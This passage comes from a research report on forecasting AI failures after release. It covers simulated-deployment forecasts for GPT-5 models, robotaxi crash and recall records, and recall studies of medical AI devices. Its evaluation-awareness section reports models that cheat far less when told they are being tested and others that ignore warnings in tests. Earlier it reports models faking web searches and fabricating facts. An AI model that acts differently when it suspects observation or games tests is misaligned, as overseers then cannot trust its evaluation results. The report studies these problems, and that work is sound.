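The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 did would have given a much closer forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model. The largest errors remained, which suggested that they came from differences between the simulation and the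 live service, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main problem, a difference in how the simulation generated replies. Their explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the error, so another blind forecast would be a better test of the repair.

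Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. This may be chance with so few cases, but a developer should not assume that simulation errors will cancel out.

#### Comparison with difficult prompts

Developers often test new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has a set of these prompts for nine of the content categories. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation over three releases, looking at cases in which the real rate of misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the prompts did so in 7.

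Two of the three releases had already happened when the researchers ran the simulations, so only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. The gap also depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. None of the models failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. That is a real weakness, but a developer might fix it by writing harder prompts. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the difficult prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

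The simulation's estimates were also closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates than those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories. The overall difference was narrowly significant by the usual statistical test, but the researchers do not treat it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the original pre-release forecasts, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

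#### Comparison with assuming no change

The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours than the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but the simulation's average score was slightly worse. This is partly because the two models were so similar. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

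A developer cannot use that distinction directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Trusting the simulation whenever it forecast a large change from the previous model's real rate would not have worked well for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviours, but for four of them, including calculator hacking and fabricated facts, the previous model's rate was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the forecast was. It is safer to simulate both models and compare the simulated rates, as Williams and colleagues did when predicting whether rates would rise or fall, because errors that affect both simulations equally then cancel.

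The forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated across all behaviours and releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. Anyone who knew the previous rates could have predicted that fabricated facts would be more frequent than extremism.

Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. Some of it probably came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. A forecast based on January's conversations could therefore be wrong in April even if the simulation were perfect. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used more recent conversations.

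#### The smallest failure rate it can detect

The audit's detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour was about one in 35,000 replies (0.003%). This assumes that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour at the limit would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers found no new behaviour above this limit in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

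In a service that gives a billion answers a day, a fault just below the limit would still appear almost 29,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as Jones and colleagues concentrate on the riskiest prompts.

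The only evidence that the audit can find something new comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, and it detected the behaviour. This was a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about, so detecting it gives little indication of how many others the audit would catch.

### New users, new tools and new kinds of system

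Deployment simulation needs conversations from an earlier deployment, so it suits a company that is replacing one chatbot with a slightly better one. The GPT-5 series was therefore a favourable case. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it had no comparable conversations to replay, so this method could not have predicted the medical spam.

Old conversations also contain only requests that people thought worth making. If a chatbot cannot make payments, few users will ask it to pay an invoice, so replaying their conversations will not show how a successor that can make payments handles a forged invoice. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as evidence about large jumps in what a model can do. Trager raises a similar objection to iterative deployment, that lessons from one system may not apply to a very different one.

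The method can still show how a new model will handle old uses, which is valuable because most existing customers will probably continue them. For new uses, a developer could first release the system to a small group, collect their conversations, and replay those with each later version before widening access. The forecast would then apply to people like the first users. A company without an earlier product would have to start this way, and a company that publishes models for download may never see its users' conversations.

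OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that labs usually cannot share users' private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, while guessing would be right half the time.

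That is accurate enough for an outside tester to find large problems, but not to certify a small improvement. Old data can still be useful, since most forecasts were within a factor of three even though the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and involved much weaker models. But these were chatbot conversations, so they are weak evidence about agents that edit files or spend money. Outside testers also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

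#### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay because each step depends on the state of other systems. If an agent deleted a file last month, the file is no longer there for the new model to find. Running the untested model on live systems would solve this, but it might cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. To keep its responses realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6%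 of the time.

Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is more useful than showing that simulated sessions look real to a judge, because a realistic session can still produce the wrong failure rate. But OpenAI can reconstruct its own engineers' working environment unusually well. Reproducing the state of a customer's email account, bank and suppliers would be much harder. A company that has already seen its agents fail in use can also write tests based on those failures, as OpenAI did for a long-running model.

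### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they rarely look like tests, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less. A model can behave differently in a test without intending to deceive. It may have learned to answer exam-like questions differently.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify complete sessions as tests or real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched for what they call metagaming, reasoning about how someone will score or supervise the work.

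| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that a separate copy classified as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Sessions in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Sessions with metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or people trying out the model for fun. Its near-perfect score shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests when asked, but not that it did so unprompted or behaved differently. The other two measures come closer to showing those things, and they also differ greatly between conventional tests and real use.

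In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations it had originally taken part in. A new model that takes over an old conversation might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 did continue its predecessor's conversations. The simulation predicted signs of evaluation awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 2.2. A more capable model might be better at detecting that the earlier replies came from another model.

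More recent models seem to think about tests much more often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from tests of unreleased models in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

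The 96% figure covers one test, and Mythos 5.2 can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. Judging how well it distinguishes tests from real work also requires knowing how often it considers this possibility in ordinary use. If the rate there were also 96%, its suspicion would not help it distinguish the two, and its behaviour in tests might be a good guide to its behaviour in real use. GPT-5.2's rates in real use were too low for this explanation to apply.

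Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests and scored how far the model's awareness of being tested influenced what it did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link that awareness to a specific choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The objection is fair because a reader cannot correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

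#### Which way the bias goes

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested can help show whether its test results predict its behavior after release, though their findings differ. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This suggests that its ordinary test results were too reassuring, although suppressing part of a model may have side effects.

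A simpler experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one deliberately tempting task.

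An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite bias. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what was being tested. For example, a model that mistakes a test of whether it heeds warnings for a programming exam might ignore a warning to finish the task.

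Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured substantially raised their success rates if the description was correct and substantially lowered them if it was wrong. This may explain why the single sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. It announced a test and revealed that the test was about behaviour. The experiments used different models and tasks, though, so Fable 5.2 may simply be more sensitive to being tested.

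Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer cannot correct for it by always adjusting results in the same direction. Repeating a test with and without a description of its purpose takes little extra work and shows how much the description changes the results. To measure how far the model's behaviour in tests still differs from its behaviour in real use, the developer has to compare the two, as OpenAI has begun to do. For a new model, this is possible only once someone is using it for real work.

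## Crash records and recalls of robotaxis

Robotaxis have carried passengers without a driver since 2020, and their record is better measured than that of any other AI system in public use. Operators know how many miles their cars have driven, American rules require them to report crashes, and people drive on the same streets, so the cars' crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Chatbot companies can count messages, but they don't have to report bad answers, and nobody knows how often a friend or a search engine would have given equally bad ones.

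Under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, issued in June 2021, operators of driverless cars must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, whoever was at fault. They must also report many minor crashes. The order covers only crashes, so an operator does not have to file a crash report if its robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

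### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the longest record. It first tested its cars with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who could take over, and then without one. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed over the next five years. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

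By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities. It still expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). Waymo has staged its release on a large scale, but millions of miles on city streets were poor evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

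### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison of robotaxi and human crashes is by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. For each area, they divided the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive there. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

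Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than this benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The largest reduction was 96%, for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo now updates the comparison itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures were about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo, or 95% fewer. The table shows the most common types of injury crash.

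| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
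| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that never runs a red light can avoid causing many crashes at intersections, but it cannot stop a distracted driver from hitting it from behind. That is probably the main reason for the smaller difference. But the totals don't show who hit whom, and they would look much the same if Waymo's cars sometimes braked unexpectedly.

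Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. By the standard method that Waymo uses for crash rates, they are consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is narrower, about 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark, which matter more. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo looks 90% safer than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% safer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco.

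#### Too few miles to compare deaths

Kalra and Paddock's minimum for showing that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers is 275 million miles without a death. Waymo must have passed that mileage soon after June 2026, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo did not cause that crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's speeding. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

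Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. Even if each of the three serious crashes had killed one person, its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national human rate in 2013. Waymo's cars are therefore unlikely to be many times deadlier than human drivers, but it is not yet known whether they are less deadly. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

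Waymo also points to simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Since the software also doesn't speed or drive drunk, fewer deaths seem likely. But simulations of human crashes can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that human drivers don't.

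#### Disputes over the benchmark

The main data and the best-known analyses come from Waymo, which counts its own miles, writes its own crash reports and employs the researchers. It publishes its mileage, the human benchmarks and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, but they cannot easily check whether a crash report was complete.

Critics also question which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued for comparing driverless cars with careful, sober drivers in modern vehicles, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Koopman's objection is reasonable, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion about injuries. If careful drivers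 had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than those careful drivers.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving modern cars (model years 2018 to 2021). Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on what Waymo reports to NHTSA.

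The correction for unreported human crashes is another weak point, because it is a national estimate and reporting rates may vary by city. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Some Waymo cars also drive empty, which reduces the chance that a crash injures someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, about the same as for injuries.

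The objection about what the comparison omits is harder to answer. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. That makes the two rates comparable, but if a stalled robotaxi makes two other drivers swerve into each other, the crash does not count against it. Waymo also combines data from all its software versions since the service began. This makes the results more precise, but a fault introduced by one update could be hard to detect among hundreds of millions of earlier miles.

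### Faults that crash rates do not show

Waymo had recalled its cars six times by June 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and it issued two more recalls in November. The first three, in 2024 and 2025, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. The other five mostly concerned dangerous behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone. Waymo owns all the cars, so it usually handles a recall by updating their software or restricting where they may drive.

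| Fault | Vehicles | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (recall filed December 2025) | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring; also a media report | New software on all cars 56 days after the first known event |
| Driving into flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | One empty car drove on into flood water | Restrictions the same day; permanent fix still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
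| Entering freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | 13 cars did so in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway restrictions, then new software on all cars 79 days after the first event |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | 11 more cases after the June fix | Freeway rides stopped; no permanent fix by the end of November |
| Misjudging officers who direct traffic (November 2026) | 4,488 | A collision | New software on all cars before Waymo filed the recall |

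#### School buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo robotaxis would stop for such a bus and then drive on, because the software wrongly classified them as being in the bus's way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The rule about not blocking buses had been in the software for some time, but it caused the fault only after this change.

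Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a car in Georgia. By then Waymo's engineers had noticed that these cases were becoming more common, and they found the cause that month. The company installed new software between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

That repair was fast for a car fault, but incomplete. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed its buses, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In one case a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that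 the company refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading students, then prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, also reports that five human drivers passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the remote worker made the mistake.

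In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The software therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate for either period because NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations for school bus violations since March.

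These failures are also unusually easy to find, because many school buses carry cameras that record cars passing them, and school districts count the violations. Few other places where a robotaxi might break the rules are monitored this way.

#### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, the company stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy. A restriction like this works only if the company can predict where the danger will be, but it is a good use of post-release monitoring because it removes most of the danger before engineers find a proper solution.

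In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way, because the software either did not recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the company restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

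Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a driver's video of it spread online. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, and that this was the second stop that year in California.

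Nobody was hurt in the autumn cases. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe, since the true collision rate could still be almost one in four (the exact 95% upper bound, which the rule of three approximates). The entries also suggest that Waymo had not tested its June repair on a wide enough range of closures. A company that learns from use has to test its system before release and then test each fix, usually under more time pressure because it has suspended part of its service.

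The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo obeyed the officer's signal, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

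### The Cruise crash

Crash statistics depend on operators telling regulators the truth. In October 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and one of Waymo's main rivals, did not tell regulators everything about a crash involving one of its driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit her and stopped on top of her.

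The car's software misread the crash as a collision with the side of the vehicle, and its programmed response was to move out of traffic. It pulled towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. A human driver would almost certainly have kept the car still. The first impact may have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the dragging was a failure of the software. Simulations of ordinary fatal crashes would probably not have revealed this failure, because they normally end at the impact.

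Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Its staff met regulators that day and tried to show them the full video, but internet problems interrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

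Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators about the video. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The software repair took about five weeks. Cruise could probably have survived the fault, as Waymo has survived several, if it had described the crash fully on the first day. The case also shows that crash data can give a correct failure rate but omit the fault that needs fixing. The crash would have counted as a pedestrian injury under NHTSA's order even without the detail Cruise left out, but that detail revealed the fault, which other companies could then have checked for in their own software.

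### Whether rivals can rely on Waymo's record

Other companies are now entering the market with far fewer miles. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas, and Tesla began a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Waymo's record helps them by showing that a driverless car can have far fewer injury crashes than people do on the same streets, but it is weak evidence about any other company's car, which has different sensors, software and remote staff. When Cruise and Waymo were both driving without safety drivers in San Francisco in 2023, a regulator who judged one by the other's record would have made a serious mistake.

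A new robotaxi company can gather some evidence of safety fairly quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A company would therefore need about 14 million driverless miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate. Miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that would otherwise be counted.

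Waymo can rely on its own earlier record more safely, though not completely. Waymo reported in its June update that by early 2026 it had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, with 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This suggests that good results in one city carry over to another with similar roads. It is too early to tell whether the same is true for serious injuries. Waymo had no serious injuries in Atlanta in 8.6 million miles, but there is about a 15% chance that human drivers would also have none over that distance. Waymo has driven too little on freeways to publish any comparison with human drivers there.

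## Clinical studies and recalls of medical AI

Too few companies run robotaxis to compare those that tested thoroughly with those that did not, but a rough comparison is possible with medical AI. American hospitals can buy well over 1,000 AI devices. Some had clinical trials before they went on sale and others had no clinical study, so researchers have been able to check which ones the manufacturers later recalled.

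### Clearance by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices for sale through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For example, a company whose software marks possible tumours on lung scans can compare it with an older program that does the same job. Unlike a drug maker, the company usually doesn't have to test its product on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 AI devices, of which 877 (97%) took this route. FDA rules let a company base the comparison on a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

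Many companies run studies anyway. The FDA's public documents report a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, state that there was none for 218, and don't mention the subject for the other 180. Only 246 of the 505 reported studies have a known design. Of these, 193 were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on stored scans or records, 41 followed new patients, and 12 assigned patients at random. A retrospective study can show how many known tumours the software finds, but not whether a busy radiologist pays attention to the marks or whether patients do better as a result.

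*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

### Two studies of recalls

A recall is a formal correction or removal of a product, and for software the correction is often an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The number of recalls overstates the number of separate faults, because a single recall that covered three products counted three times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

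Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI devices, because many of them, such as those the FDA cleared in 2023, were too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for this with survival curves, which they used to estimate that manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly rate roughly halves after the first year and again after the third. Faults tend to surface early, which is an argument for watching a new device most closely in its first year.

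Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Each estimate is adjusted for the other factor, medical specialty, and whether the device was cleared before or after 2020.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, modelling the time from authorisation to recall for 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. This accounts for devices having been on sale for different periods. The model estimates a hazard ratio for each of more than 30 characteristics. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, devices with that characteristic are twice as likely to have a first recall. The method is Bayesian and starts by assuming that most characteristics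 make little difference, so it pulls weakly supported ratios towards 1.

The last column of the table gives the model's estimates for one typical product, a North American radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

| Clinical study in FDA documents | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
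| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a reported study had almost three times the recall rate of the others. Most of that difference disappears in the model, where the hazard ratio for devices whose documents don't mention a study is 1.39. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. They call the lack of a reported study one of the most significant factors, which overstates the result. By comparison, the ratio for combining software with hardware was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66).

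The second study doesn't independently confirm the first, because both teams took their devices from the same public FDA list. Ren and colleagues used the August 2024 version and Lee and colleagues used a version from less than three months later, so nearly all of the 903 devices are probably among the 950. Yet one team found 43 recalled devices and the other found 60. The later date can hardly explain the whole gap, so differences in how the teams matched recalls to products probably matter too. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a later tool for predicting recalls, the strongest predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. Its developers say this supports Lee and colleagues' findings through an independent method, but they trained the tool on Lee and colleagues' data.

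### Whether testing prevents recalls

These studies are weak evidence that companies would have fewer recalls if they tested more, though that may be true.

Recalls can happen before anyone is hurt, as most of Waymo's did. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults will also file more recalls than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would appear to have had none.

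Neither study measured how much each device was used. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million scans. It would appear in about two years in a product that reads 5 million scans a year, but would take 200 years in one that reads 50,000, so the less popular product would look safer despite having the same fault. There are signs of this in the data. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, about ten times as many per device as other companies. They probably sell far more of each product. Recalls of devices without validation also covered more units on average (about 12,200, compared with 6,500), although a few very large recalls dominate that average.

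Manufacturer type and clinical validation are hard to separate. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a company was public, but this is a crude proxy for how many patients its product reached. They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early, which is plausible but untested.

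They also didn't adjust for hardware. The FDA's list includes whole scanners with some AI inside. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. A new model of an old scanner may well be cleared without a clinical study and later recalled over a faulty part. It would then count as an untested AI device that failed, though a trial of its AI would not have found the fault. In Lee and colleagues' data, 27 of the 182 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which image-reading software is unlikely to cause.

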